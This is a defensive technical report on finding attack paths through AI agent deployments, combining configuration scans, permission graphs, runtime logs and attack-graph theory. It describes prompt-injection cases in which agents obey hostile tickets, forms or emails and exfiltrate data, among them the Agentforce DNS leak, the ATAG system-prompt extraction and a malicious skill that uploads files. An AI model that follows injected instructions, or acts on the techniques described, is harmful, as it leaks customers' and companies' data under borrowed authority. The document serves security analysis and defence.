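# Attack Paths in AI Agent Deployments: Linking Misconfigurations, Runtime Anomalies and Identity Relationships

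## What an agent deployment contains and what an attack path is

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can take actions as well as write text. Companies use agents to answer support requests, update sales records and issue refunds, which requires access to company systems. An attack path is a chain of steps from an attacker's starting point to something worth protecting, such as a customer database. Security tools increasingly look for attack paths through an agent by combining three records: the agent's configuration, the permissions of the accounts it uses, and the log of what it did while running. Software can join these records into a graph, a map of points and connecting lines, in which a chain of lines may run from a hostile email to a stolen file. The graph can show a possible theft in the same way as one that has already happened.

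*ReLeak* (Simonovich, December 2026) described three ways an attacker could use an incoming email to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, without the victim clicking on anything.

### The parts of a deployment

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a hybrid of an AI model and ordinary software. The model plans from a running text called its context, which begins with the operator's standing instructions and the user's request. It then produces either an answer or a tool call, which names a function and gives the values to run it with. The software runs the function and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again on the updated text. The paper divides tools into retrieval tools, which bring information in, and execution tools, which change something outside the agent, such as by writing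 a file, sending an email or running a command. Many agents also have a memory that holds facts and records of earlier work, sometimes across sessions.

A connector links the agent to an outside system. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. When the MCP project released the current version in July, it reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a design in which a host application creates a separate client for each server, and each server gives access to a resource such as a set of files or a database. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) lists what servers offer the model, which includes tools to call, resources to read and templates for prompts. No server should be able to read the whole conversation or look into another server.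 The host can, because it gathers the context from all of them. The separation therefore ends at the model, where a line from a support ticket and a row from a customer table become parts of the same text.

The agent also needs credentials, the passwords and keys that give it access to other systems. According to *MalTool* (2026), developers commonly keep these in a plain settings file on the same disk as the agent's memory and documents. The agent's execution identity is the account whose permissions apply when it acts. This account may belong to someone other than the person who requested the work.

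The last part of a deployment is its logs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, advises operators to record which versions of the prompts, policies and tool lists were in use, and to send data on tool use and errors to their central security monitoring. In practice, the evidence is often spread across several logs, because the agent's platform, the database and the mail server each keep their own.

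In a hypothetical deployment, a helpdesk agent reads and replies to support tickets, which anyone on the internet can file. The employee who built the agent connected it to the company's systems through their own account, so it acts under that account no matter who wrote the ticket. That account can read the customer database, and the agent can send email to any address.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not authorise. In direct injection, the attacker gives the text to the model as its user. In indirect injection, the attacker puts it in something the agent will read later, such as a web page or a document, and does not need to interact with the agent. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) groups support tickets with emails and web pages as content that an attacker may control, even though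 a ticket's author is the customer the agent serves. The criterion in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) is that the source has no legitimate authority to direct the system.

Developers intend the operator's instructions to outrank the user's, and the user's to outrank anything in third-party content (*On Task, Off Track*, 2026). The helpdesk agent may use a ticket to learn which product is broken, but it must not take on a different job because of text in the ticket. However, the model receives all these instructions and content as text in one context, and the ranking holds only to the extent that the model follows it.

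Models differ widely in how well they resist injections. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models on injections that presented a dangerous action as a necessary part of the user's task. The fifteen flagship models attempted the unauthorised action 19% of the time on average, and the twelve cheaper ones 60%. One flagship model never attempted it, and two of the cheaper models did in every trial. The tools were sandboxed, so these figures measure attempts rather than actual theft, but a company that picks a cheap model for a busy ticket queue has some reason to worry.

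### From the ticket queue to the database

Before the helpdesk agent was deployed, strangers' tickets went into one system, customer records were kept in another, and an employee looked up records to answer the tickets. The agent now does that job with the employee's access, and it may follow instructions written in a ticket. A stranger could therefore use a ticket to reach customer records without a database password.

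Security engineers have long called this a confused deputy, meaning a program with authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the agent version this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats indirect injection as a way around authorisation, because the attacker starts the action but it runs with the user's authority. On that view, filtering out hostile text treats only the symptom, and defenders should also ask how much authority untrusted content can invoke.

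Restricting the agent to a short list of tools gives limited protection if nothing checks how it uses them. Mellafe Zuvic audited three toolkits for building agents (LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit). All three let the developer limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checked the values in each call against a policy before running it. The helpdesk agent needs an email tool to answer customers, and with defaults like these it can send a message to an attacker's address as easily as to a customer's.

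In network security, lateral movement means using access to one system or account to gain access to another. MITRE's *Lateral Movement*, an entry in a standard reference on attackers' methods, defines it more strictly as entering and controlling remote systems, often by way of several accounts. An attacker who submits a hostile ticket meets only the broader definition, because they never log in anywhere and have the use of the builder's access only while the agent obeys. The attack would meet the stricter definition if the ticket persuaded the agent to send out a stored key that the attacker then used from their own machine to take over another system. Exfiltration means moving data to a place its owner did not authorise. For the helpdesk agent, email is the obvious route.

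Willison (2025), a software developer, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. *ASTELD* (2026) applies the idea to OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own device, and treats the combination as a property of the architecture rather than a bug in the usual sense. A vendor can therefore patch one route out and still leave all three elements in place.

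Real products have had attack paths similar to the imaginary one. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes an attack chain that researchers at Zenity Labs found in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product. An outsider with no account could put hidden instructions into a public sales-enquiry form, whose contents went directly into the customer records. An agent that later processed the record would follow the instructions, look up company names and deal sizes, and leak them through DNS, the internet's system for looking up site names. This bypassed Salesforce's filter on outgoing links. Zenity pointed out that an attacker could have used the injected text to get anything the agent's query tool could reach. Salesforce completed its fix in August 2026.

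Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a Microsoft flaw in which text typed into a SharePoint form could make a Copilot agent send customer data to an attacker's email address. Microsoft has patched it. Researchers writing for the Cloud Security Alliance got a customer-support agent with an open inbox to email them the names of its data sources. They recommend specifying exactly which addresses can trigger the agent, but a helpdesk can hardly do that because its purpose is to help strangers.

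### Three records of one agent

A configuration scan checks an agent's settings against rules. For the helpdesk agent, it would find that the agent takes untrusted input, holds stored credentials and can email any address. These are posture findings, meaning weaknesses in the stored configuration, whether or not anyone has exploited them. Commercial scanners already do similar checks. Microsoft says its Defender product analyses an agent's tools and settings and flags agents that combine high autonomy with a high risk of indirect injection. The helpdesk scan alone would not show what the builder's account can access.

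That information is in the permission graph. Its nodes are accounts, roles and resources, and its edges show who can control or reach what. One edge runs from the builder's account to the customer database. This edge looks harmless because the builder needs the database for work. The agent may not appear in the graph because it has no account of its own.

The runtime log records what happened. Suppose one night the agent read 12,000 customer records in a single query and, two minutes later, sent an email with an attachment to an address outside the company. The agent normally looks up one customer per ticket, so the bulk read is a runtime anomaly, meaning recorded behaviour that departs from a rule or a learned baseline.

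Put together, the records suggest this path:

1. An outsider files a ticket that contains instructions.
2. The agent reads the ticket, and the model follows the instructions.
3. The agent reads the customer database under the builder's account.
4. The agent emails the records to an outside address.

Names for the risks along the path often come from the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list from OWASP (2025), a community that produces security guidance. In its terms, the path involves agent behaviour hijacking, tool misuse, and identity and privilege abuse. These names give people a shared vocabulary, but they are not evidence that a given deployment has the problem.

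### Possible, partly observed and confirmed paths

Suppose first that the company has the scan and the permission graph but no log. The path is then possible, meaning the collected configuration and permissions allow every step. A mail gateway that blocks attachments to unknown addresses would break the path, but the graph will still show the path if nobody added the gateway's rules to it. Microsoft cautiously describes its diagrams as illustrations of how an attacker "could" reach an agent that holds sensitive data.

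The configuration also doesn't show whether the model would follow the ticket's instructions. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), which proposes a standard inventory of deployed agents, distinguishes an inventory of the tools, data, credentials and approvals in place from a benchmark that measures behaviour. Two helpdesk agents with the same settings but different models would have the same possible attack path, even if one model followed the instructions in every hostile ticket and the other followed none.

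The bulk read and the email in the log match the end of the path, so the path is partly observed, meaning that it is a possible path and runtime events match some of its steps. These events may be a theft, or the builder may have asked the agent to send the customer list to a mailing contractor. The database and the mail server would have recorded much the same events in either case, because the account had permission for both actions. Microsoft warns that exfiltration through an agent may blend in with its normal activity, as it could here.

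A path is also partly observed when only its early steps match events in the log. For example, the log may contain a ticket with hostile instructions, followed by a polite answer and no bulk read. In that case, the attack probably failed.

A confirmed path needs evidence that each step happened and that each led to the next. Suppose investigators recover the ticket, and its text tells the agent to collect every customer record and send them all to a particular address. The trace, a step-by-step record of one run of the agent, shows that the ticket entered the context before the agent queried the database. The email went to the address in the ticket, and the mail server's copy of the attachment contains the customer rows. This evidence is enough to confirm the path. No log records why a model did something, so the claim that the ticket caused the query is still an inference, but the matching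 address makes coincidence very hard to believe.

Removing any piece of evidence weakens a specific part of the case. Without the trace, the ticket and the query might belong to separate runs on the same night. Without the attachment, nobody can tell whether the email contained 12,000 customer records.

Demonstrations by researchers need care under this scheme. The steps occurred when Zenity's payload extracted company names and deal sizes from Agentforce, but the researchers staged the attack themselves. This is good evidence that the path worked, but not that a criminal ever used it. That distinction is easily lost in retelling. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, covers the Copilot flaw and a similar one in Agentforce. Its headline reports leaks, while its AI-generated summary describes vulnerabilities that a security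 firm discovered and the two vendors patched.

Graphs can blur the grades further, because a line looks the same whether it stands for a permission or an event. One remedy is to include only events. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which concerns automated investigation of cloud intrusions, requires every point and line in its incident graph to be backed by an observed field in the evidence. In the helpdesk example, if someone had deleted the ticket, a graph built this way would show a query and an email but nothing connecting them to an outsider. The graph would match the evidence, but it would not help the company find the weakness that let the outsider in.

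Other designs keep both kinds of information. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) holds configuration and runtime observations in separate graphs with explicit links between them. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) puts them in a single graph and links an agent's actions to the capabilities its configuration gave it. In the helpdesk example, a bulk read by an employee's account looks much more alarming once an analyst can see from a joined graph that strangers' tickets steer the software using that account. How much a joined graph helps depends on what it adds to each set of records alone, and on what it cannot establish even when the records fit together well.

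## What attack-graph theory can prove

Methods for computing attack paths long predate AI agent deployments. An attack graph shows the steps open to an attacker, the conditions each step needs and the access it gives. To build one, software starts from what the attacker can already do and finds the steps whose conditions hold. It adds the access those steps would give and repeats the search until it finds nothing new. The software works from a description of the system and a list of possible steps, so whatever it proves applies only to the system and steps as described.

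### From attack templates to logic rules

The idea of generating these graphs by machine goes back to 1998, when Phillips and Swiler's *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* proposed a tool with three inputs: templates of known attacks broken into single steps, a file describing the network, and a profile of the attacker's skills and equipment. The tool would link the steps that fitted the network and the attacker, so a path could combine pieces of several known attacks into a new one. Phillips and Swiler expected that updating the network file by hand would be tedious and error-prone.

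*Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004) reprints a 2002 paper in which Oleg Sheyner and colleagues used a model checker, a program that searches the states a system can reach for any that break a stated property. Each state described the whole network, including the attacker's privileges on every machine. The property was that the attacker never gains full control of a database machine undetected, and the resulting attack graph contained every sequence of steps that broke it. Describing whole states requires a lot of computation as the model grows. With two target machines, the run took about five seconds. After the team added two machines and four kinds of attack, the graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges and took two hours to build.

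Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, answered that the larger example needed at most 229 nodes, one for each true-or-false item in the model. They get this smaller graph by assuming that an attacker never loses access once gained.

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) made the same assumption and described both the network and the attack steps in Datalog, a simple logic language. Scanners supplied the facts about each machine. The rules described general methods of attack, so a newly reported bug usually needed only a new fact. The program analysed a simulated network of 2,000 machines in about 16 seconds. On a real network with 700 users, it found that an outsider could exploit a flaw in an image library to reach users' files, and the administrators patched the flaw. The same machines had three other flaws that only account holders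 could exploit. The administrators trusted all account holders, so they could leave those flaws unpatched and avoid a reboot.

### The helpdesk path as a derivation

MulVAL's notation also suits the helpdesk agent. Each rule below starts with the conclusion, followed by ":-", which means "if", and then the conditions. Capitalised words can stand for anything of the right kind.

```
1. canInstruct(Person, Agent) :-
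       canWrite(Person, Source), reads(Agent, Source).
2. canActAs(Person, Identity) :-
       canInstruct(Person, Agent), runsAs(Agent, Identity).
3. canRead(Person, Data) :-
       canActAs(Person, Identity), mayRead(Identity, Data).
```

In words, whoever can write to something an agent reads can instruct the agent. Whoever can instruct an agent can act as its execution identity, and whoever acts as an identity can read what it reads. The company's records supply four facts:

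```
canWrite(outsider, ticketQueue).
reads(helpdeskAgent, ticketQueue).
runsAs(helpdeskAgent, builder).
mayRead(builder, customerDatabase).
```

The derivation takes three steps:

1. The outsider can write to the ticket queue and the agent reads it, so by rule 1 the outsider can instruct the agent.
2. The agent runs as the builder, so by rule 2 the outsider can act as the builder.
3. The builder may read the customer database, so by rule 3 the outsider can read it too.

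The first three facts come from the agent's configuration and the fourth from the permission graph, so deriving the path requires both records. A fourth rule, covering agents that can email any address, would extend the path to data leaving the company. None of the facts come from the runtime log, so the derivation would be the same whether or not the agent had ever read 12,000 records in one night.

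### What a derivation proves

A derivation proves its conclusion if the facts and rules are right. An administrator can check the facts against the system, but mistakes in the rules are harder to spot. Rule 2 above, for example, is too broad. Suppose the builder can also open the payroll folder, while the agent's only data tool looks up customers. The three rules would still produce a path from the ticket queue to payroll, because they give the outsider all of the builder's access. A better rule would also require the agent to have a tool that reaches the data.

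In *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, Sheyner and Wing describe their graphs as sound, meaning every path shown is a true attack, and exhaustive, meaning no attack is missing. The proof is relative to their model of the network, so a "true attack" is one that works in the model. The model leaves out ordinary network traffic and anything administrators do to hinder an attack in progress or repair the damage.

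*Identification of Attack Paths Using Kill Chain and Attack Graphs* (Sadlek, Čeleda and Tovarňák, 2022) cites the criticism that graph generators can produce unrealistic paths, for instance by simplifying how applications on a network relate to each other. The paper adds defences to its rules, so that password guessing, for example, applies only where the organisation has neither a strong password policy nor a second login check. In the helpdesk case, a similar condition on the email step would remove the false path that appears when the graph omits the mail gateway.

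### ATAG's rules for agents

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL to applications in which several agents work together. It adds facts that record which agent takes the user's input, which one produces the output, what tools each has, and how data passes between them and the outside world. Other facts list the language model behind each agent, the attacks that work on that model, and any missing guardrail, such as an input filter. Under one rule, an agent is open to prompt injection if it takes user input, runs on a model with a listed weakness and lacks an input filter. Further rules describe how the attack spreads from one agent to the next.

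Ordinary network scanners can look up software flaws in a public catalogue. Gandhi and colleagues found no equivalent for language models, so they started one. It had 44 records covering 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and attacks they ran themselves. Each record links a named attack to a model version and gives a success rate where one is available. For example, planting a poisoned document in the files a model searches worked 64% of the time against a small version of Llama 3.

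ATAG was tested on a trip planner with three agents and an email responder with five, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. In the trip planner, an instruction inserted into a travel request sent the research agent to a malicious website, where hidden text put a dangerous location on the itinerary. The attack on the email responder took two messages. The first got a reply containing one agent's internal instructions. The second asked for recent emails marked sensitive or confidential, and the responder sent back their senders, subjects and opening words. ATAG produced a graph containing each attack.

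This is a modest result, because the researchers wrote the rules to describe these attack scenarios and the graphs then reproduced them. They did not count false paths or test ATAG's accuracy as Sommestad and Sandström tested MulVAL's in 2015, and they left larger applications to future work. The two cases show that logic rules can describe attacks on agents, but not that they can find attacks nobody has thought of.

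### When the software finds no path

Datalog treats anything it cannot derive from the facts and rules as false. If someone deletes the line recording that the helpdesk agent runs as the builder, the path to the customer database disappears from the graph, although the agent works exactly as before. That line is easy to miss when the agent has no account of its own. InformIT describes another graph tool as finding every path through a network, "given the completeness of scan data". That condition is hard to meet for a company whose employees build their own agents.

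ATAG's guardrail facts make this problem worse because an analyst has to enter the absence of an input filter as a fact. If nobody checks for the filter, that fact is missing, the injection rule does not apply and the agent appears safe. This omission hides a real path, whereas forgetting the mail gateway in the helpdesk example causes a false alarm.

The rules can also be incomplete. MulVAL's original rules covered 84% of the catalogued bugs in one version of Linux. They left out bugs that only leak or alter data, because the public database did not record which data was at risk. This gap matters for agents because an attacker can use a malicious ticket to steal records without taking over any machine.

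In *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022), Tayouri, Baum and colleagues collected all the MulVAL rules they could find in print and compared them with MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. The rules could express 42 of 205 techniques, including three of the nine for exfiltration and none of the sixteen for controlling compromised machines from outside. This figure is generous, because a technique counted as covered if the rules could express one way of carrying it out. However, the covered techniques were more commonly used than average, accounting for 34% of the recorded uses by known attack groups. The survey concluded that MulVAL was not yet a reliable tool for assessing risk.

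A rule can also be too specific. ATAG's rule for data theft from the email responder requires the attacker to be able to extract the agent's internal instructions first, because the researchers' attack began that way. If the company fixed that leak, the path to the stolen emails would disappear from the graph. But an attacker who skipped the first message and guessed well in the second might still get the emails.

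A negative result is more useful if it holds under worst-case assumptions. Ou and colleagues let an administrator add imaginary bugs to a network and check whether an attack path appears. For 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of program, testing every single bug took 12 seconds and testing every pair took 273 seconds. For agents, the equivalent is to assume that every model follows any instruction it reads, as rule 1 already does. If no path appears under that assumption, the result doesn't depend on how well the model resists injection, though it still depends on the inventory and the other rules.

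### Attackers who never lose access

These graphs were small because of an assumption called monotonicity, which means that once an attacker meets the condition for a step, no later step undoes it. The software can then add each fact once and never revisit it. Without this assumption, it may have to consider every combination of facts, and each new true-or-false fact can double the number of combinations.

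Ammann and colleagues admit that some attacks break the assumption. For example, while an attacker is using a connection point on one machine to reach a second, it may be unavailable for reaching a third. They argue that the assumption does little harm because a clever attacker can switch back and forth. They don't model attackers who are caught.

An agent's access can be much shorter-lived. Suppose a ticket on Monday makes the helpdesk agent read the customer table, and a ticket on Tuesday makes it email an outsider. A monotonic graph would combine the two into a path for stealing customer data. If the agent starts each ticket with an empty context and has no lasting memory, Tuesday's run has no customer records to send. If it keeps a memory between runs, the combined path may be real. Monotonicity can therefore add false paths but does not hide real ones, which is usually the better error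 for a defender.

### Putting probabilities on the steps

A large graph may contain more paths than anyone can fix, so analysts put probabilities on the steps to rank them. Suppose the helpdesk agent has a 0.3 chance of following a hostile ticket. If it does, it has a 0.9 chance of retrieving the customer records, and if it retrieves them, the email has a 0.5 chance of getting out. The chance of the whole path is

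0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.135.

The multiplication is exact because each chance is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

Now suppose the same ticket tells the agent to try a second route as well, perhaps copying order histories to an outside website, with the same chances of 0.9 and 0.5. Each route has a 0.45 chance of working once the agent has obeyed. Treating the two paths as wholly independent gives

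1 − (1 − 0.135)² ≈ 0.25.

But both paths need the agent to follow the ticket, and it either does or doesn't. The calculation should count that step once:

0.3 × [1 − (1 − 0.45)²] ≈ 0.21.

This calculation still assumes that the two routes succeed or fail independently after the first step. Treating whole paths as independent causes an error that grows with the number of paths. With ten such routes, it gives a probability of 0.77, but the correct figure is just under 0.30 because the attack can't be more likely than its first step. The shared step is also the best place to spend money on defenses. With two routes, halving the chance that the agent obeys cuts the total from 0.21 to about 0.10, while halving the chance that one route's email or upload gets out cuts it only to 0.17.

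ATAG handles shared steps crudely. When several paths lead to the same goal, it uses the highest score, which would be too low in the two-route example, at 0.135. When a step has several conditions, it multiplies their scores even if they depend on the same earlier event. In the email responder, it would therefore count the chance of the first injection four times in the score for data theft. If that chance were 0.3, it would contribute a factor of 0.0081 instead of 0.3. Bayesian attack graphs, which Tayouri and colleagues trace to 2005, can handle shared steps correctly because each node has a table of conditional probabilities, but the survey found no tool for generating them.

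The numbers in attack graphs are often guesses. Phillips and Swiler suggested getting them from experts, attack statistics and experiments. In the paper that Longstaff and Wing reprint, Sheyner's team assigned detection rates arbitrarily and calculated a 0.2 chance that the intruder would succeed unnoticed. Adding a sensor between the two target machines cut this to 0.025, while adding one on the database machine cut it only to 0.16. An administrator can repeat the comparison with different guesses, and if the same sensor keeps giving the lower chance, the exact figures matter less.

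### Why a model's response is a poor yes-or-no edge

In an ordinary network, a web server either has a certain bug or it doesn't, and this stays the same until someone changes the software. A language model may follow a hostile ticket in one run and ignore the same ticket in the next, because the software usually chooses each word partly at random. The response also depends on the wording of the ticket and the rest of the context.

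ATAG stores attack success rates but uses them only for scoring. Its rules depend only on whether an attack is listed for a model, so an attack that works 2% of the time creates the same edge as one that works 98%. ATAG also assigns the weakness to the model rather than the agent, so two agents with different instructions get the same edge if they run on the same model.

A single probability is more informative than a yes or no, but it doesn't account for repeated attempts. If each ticket had an independent 0.3 chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten would work is 97%. Real attempts are not independent, because a wording that fails once may fail every time, but the attacker can read the agent's reply and try a different wording.

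Testing can't easily justify a "no" either. A company might send its agent 300 hostile tickets and see it ignore all of them. If the true success rate were 1% per ticket, that would still happen about one time in twenty. An attacker who then sent another 300 tickets would have a 95% chance of getting at least one through. The result would also apply only to the kinds of ticket and the model version the company tested.

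When graphing possible paths, it is safer to assume that any agent that reads untrusted text can be fooled by it. Probabilities are more useful for deciding which paths to fix first, as long as the analyst accounts for the fact that agents sharing a model probably share its weaknesses. If a text has fooled the first agent in a chain, its chance of fooling a second agent on the same model is likely to be higher than the model's average.

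## Evidence from configuration scans

The rules for the helpdesk agent depended on facts such as which queue it reads and whose account it uses. A configuration scan collects such facts without running the agent.

### How a setting becomes a finding

A scanner first needs a list of agents. For Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents with little or no code, Defender gets the list from the platform. According to Microsoft's *Discover and protect your Copilot Studio AI Agents (Preview)*, a security administrator has to turn on the connection in Defender, and a Power Platform administrator has to turn it on in Power Platform, which hosts Copilot Studio. Since July 2026 the customer has also needed a licence for Agent 365, Microsoft's service for managing agents. Microsoft calls the Agent 365 registry the "single source of truth" for the inventory.

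When Microsoft launched the feature, Zou (2025) explained in *Start Secure and Stay Secure on your AI Agent Journey* that Defender collects each agent's instructions, identities and connected tools. Defender stores them in a table whose columns include the agent's triggers, its skills and how its tools log in. The table holds snapshots of each agent over time, and Microsoft's sample query selects the latest one and excludes deleted agents.

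A rule is a query on this table. One of Microsoft's rules looks for agents that could email data to an attacker. It reports an agent if the agent's model decides which tools to use and its maker has preset none of the values for the tool that sends email. The model then chooses the recipient at runtime, so Microsoft warns that an injected instruction could make it send internal data to an outsider. The helpdesk agent would match this rule even if it had never sent an email. The rule would apparently miss an agent with a preset subject line but a free choice of recipient, because that agent's list of preset values is not empty.

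### Ten misconfigurations in Copilot Studio

In February 2026, Microsoft published ten common misconfigurations of Copilot Studio agents and 17 queries for finding them. The table groups the misconfigurations by what each contributes to an attack path.

| Contribution to a path | Misconfiguration | What the queries look for |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Broad sharing | Agents open to a whole organisation or to several |
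| Entry | No authentication | Agents that people can use without logging in |
| Excess authority | Author authentication | Published agents or MCP tools that use the maker's account |
| Excess authority | Hard-coded credentials | Passwords or keys written into the agent |
| Risky action | Email | Recipients chosen by the model, or outside mailboxes |
| Risky action | Direct web requests | Unencrypted connections, unusual ports, or services that already have a managed connector |
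| Risky action | MCP tools | Any agent that has one |
| Missing oversight | No instructions | Published agents whose model plans its own steps without instructions |
| Missing oversight | Dormant parts | Agents, actions and connections that have fallen out of use |
| Missing oversight | No active owner | Agents whose owner's account is disabled |

Some settings contribute to more than one step of an attack path. An agent without authentication logs in to protected resources as its creator, according to *Copilot Studio AI Agents*, an entry in an index of Microsoft's queries. A stranger who can open the agent may therefore also get the creator's access. An attacker who steals a hard-coded credential may be able to use it from their own machine, even after the agent has stopped running.

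Some rules are also better indicators of weakness than others. The MCP rule reports every agent with an MCP tool, so a match is closer to an inventory entry than a weakness. The instructions rule only checks that instructions exist, so an agent told to "help with anything" would pass. A missing owner gives an attacker no access, but it means someone is less likely to notice or fix the agent's other problems.

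Microsoft illustrates the list with an example helpdesk agent. A member of the support team connects the agent to a company database through an MCP tool, then turns off authentication because only colleagues are supposed to use it. Microsoft says this agent has more than half of the ten risks but doesn't name them. The MCP tool and the missing authentication are clear from the description, and broad sharing is likely, but the rest depend on settings Microsoft doesn't describe.

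Microsoft says it sees these misconfigurations "in the wild", so real companies have them. It gives no counts and doesn't say how many agents it examined, so we can't tell how common each problem is. The list is numbered, but nothing indicates that the order reflects frequency.

Microsoft (2026) found that, among AI services running in the cloud, 15% of remote MCP servers were severely insecure and let people reach sensitive data and operations without logging in. It also attributed more than half of the exploitations of cloud-native systems to misconfigurations. It gives no sample size for either figure, and the second doesn't show how likely a misconfigured system is to be exploited. If 60 of 100 break-ins began with a misconfiguration, the risk to each misconfigured system would still depend on whether there were 600 such systems or 600,000.

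### How acceptable settings combine into a path

Microsoft Defender's attack-path feature combines settings, network connections, permissions and known software flaws in a graph of the company's cloud. It searches forward, as is usual for attack graphs, from a weakness an outsider can reach to something critical. Defender also probes exposed systems to check that they are reachable from outside, but this tests only the entry point, and the later steps still rest on the collected data.

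Microsoft's *Identify attack paths and choke points* works through a path at a fictional healthcare company:

1. An attacker finds a virtual machine that is open to the internet.
2. The machine has a known software flaw, which the attacker exploits.
3. From there the attacker reaches a storage account that several services share.
4. The storage account leads to an Azure OpenAI service with access to patient health data.

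The last step is the least clear, because Microsoft doesn't explain whether the attacker finds a key in the storage account, changes a file the model reads, or does something else. Those attacks need different permissions, so an analyst needs to know which one the line represents before judging whether it works.

In another of Microsoft's examples, the attack path runs from an internet-exposed interface to a coordinator agent, which assigns work to other agents. Each setting in such a deployment can be justified. Customers need the public interface, the coordinator has to direct other agents, and one of those agents needs transaction records to answer questions about them. Together, these settings may give a stranger's message a route to the records, even if the customer-facing agent cannot read them itself.

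The danger can also come from a change outside the agent. kagent is a framework for running agents on Kubernetes, a system that manages software across a group of machines. Microsoft found that kagent requires no login by default, though a default installation isn't exposed to the internet. A team might accept the missing login on a private network. If someone later exposes the service, anonymous visitors can ask its agents to start highly privileged programs or hand over stored keys. The agent's own settings don't change, so a scanner that reads only those settings would miss the exposure.

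The default Kubernetes installation of Mage AI, a platform for building data pipelines, was open to the internet, required no login, and ran under an account with almost complete control of the machines. Attackers exploited it, and Mage AI turned authentication on by default after Microsoft reported the problem.

Three yes-or-no settings like these can combine in eight ways. Separate rules would raise at least one finding for seven of them, but only one combination gives an anonymous outsider access to a powerful account. Some of the other six flagged combinations still need fixing, since a public service without a login can also leak data through a weak account.

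Microsoft calls an empty list of attack paths in Defender a "positive security signal", which is true only for the attacks the search covers, as with any attack graph. Microsoft says the list may be empty because the feature now focuses on exploitable external threats and leaves out broader scenarios. Its examples of starting weaknesses are exposed endpoints, misconfigured access and leaked credentials. A public ticket queue that works as intended is none of these, so Defender could miss the path from a hostile ticket to the customer database.

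### Reading the agent's code

Developers write many agents as ordinary programs, so much of the evidence for a scan is in the code. Static analysis examines this code without running it. A typical tool has a list of sensitive operations, such as running a command or querying a database, and traces data through the code to see whether outside text can reach one of them.

General-purpose code scanners cover few of the flaws specific to agents. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner with rules for agent tools, stored credentials and MCP settings. On 22 samples containing 42 known flaws, it found 40 and raised six false alarms. Semgrep and Bandit, two widely used code scanners, found 10 and 11 respectively, with no false alarms. Zhang and colleagues also assembled the test set, so the scores probably favor their tool, but the gap also reflects missing coverage in the other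 scanners. Semgrep, for example, did not cover the flaws in MCP settings.

Agent programs also contain connections that don't look like connections in ordinary code. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFlow*, give the example of a research agent that can search the web and hand work to a second agent, which can send email. No function in the research agent calls the email tool. The framework creates the link when it reads the list of permitted handoffs. AgentFlow turns such declarations into a graph and reports a risk when three conditions hold:

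- text from a prompt can influence an agent
- the agent can reach a sensitive tool
- the influenced text can enter the values passed to that tool

AgentFlow reported such risks in 238 of 5,399 public agent programs. Wang and colleagues checked 100 reports by hand and judged 73 correct. In 25 of the other 27, the text could reach the tool, but the researchers considered the tool harmless, often because it only read files or ran read-only database queries. That standard is too lenient for data theft, since the helpdesk attack needs only a read-only query to collect the customer records.

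They also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no reported risks, and found nine risks the scanner had missed. The scanner had reported nothing for more than 5,000 of the programs, so a similar miss rate could leave many vulnerable agents undetected.

A tool that reaches a sensitive operation is not necessarily vulnerable. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) illustrates this with three tools that run the same kind of command. The first passes on text from the agent, the second overwrites that text with a fixed value, and the third checks it against a list of permitted commands. A scanner that only recognises the operation treats all three alike. Despite the paper's title, its system, AgentSecGraph, uses a predefined list to find operations. It then adds evidence about where the input comes from and what checks surround the operation.

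Cui ran the system on 67 public code collections, and it found 23,866 sensitive operations in 51 minutes. It traced an input to 41% of them and found a possible safeguard for 13%. Cui separately reproduced 22 behaviours under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one awaited disclosure, and the other 20 had protections or limits on their use that kept them from counting as vulnerabilities. The 22 were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate an overall rate, but they are a good reason not to assume that every sensitive operation is a problem.

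In a further test on nine cases, the full graph kept 91% of the relevant security information, compared with 20% for a view showing only the operation. This gap is partly by design, since the simpler view excludes the other information. It is more telling that AgentSecGraph recovered no information about privileges in any of the 67 collections. The code may show that the helpdesk agent queries a database, but the permissions of the account the agent uses are usually recorded elsewhere.

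### Instructions in plain language

Some of an agent's behaviour comes from written instructions, which are harder to scan. Agents can load skills, which are folders of instructions for a task, sometimes with scripts. A malicious skill for summarising spreadsheets might tell the agent to upload each file to an outside address "for validation", without containing any harmful code for a scanner to find.

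*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying et al., 2026) tested six detectors on skills from seven datasets. Detectors that used a language model were generally more accurate than those that used only fixed rules, which could flag a harmless use of the word "ignore" as an injection. The best detector overall missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones.

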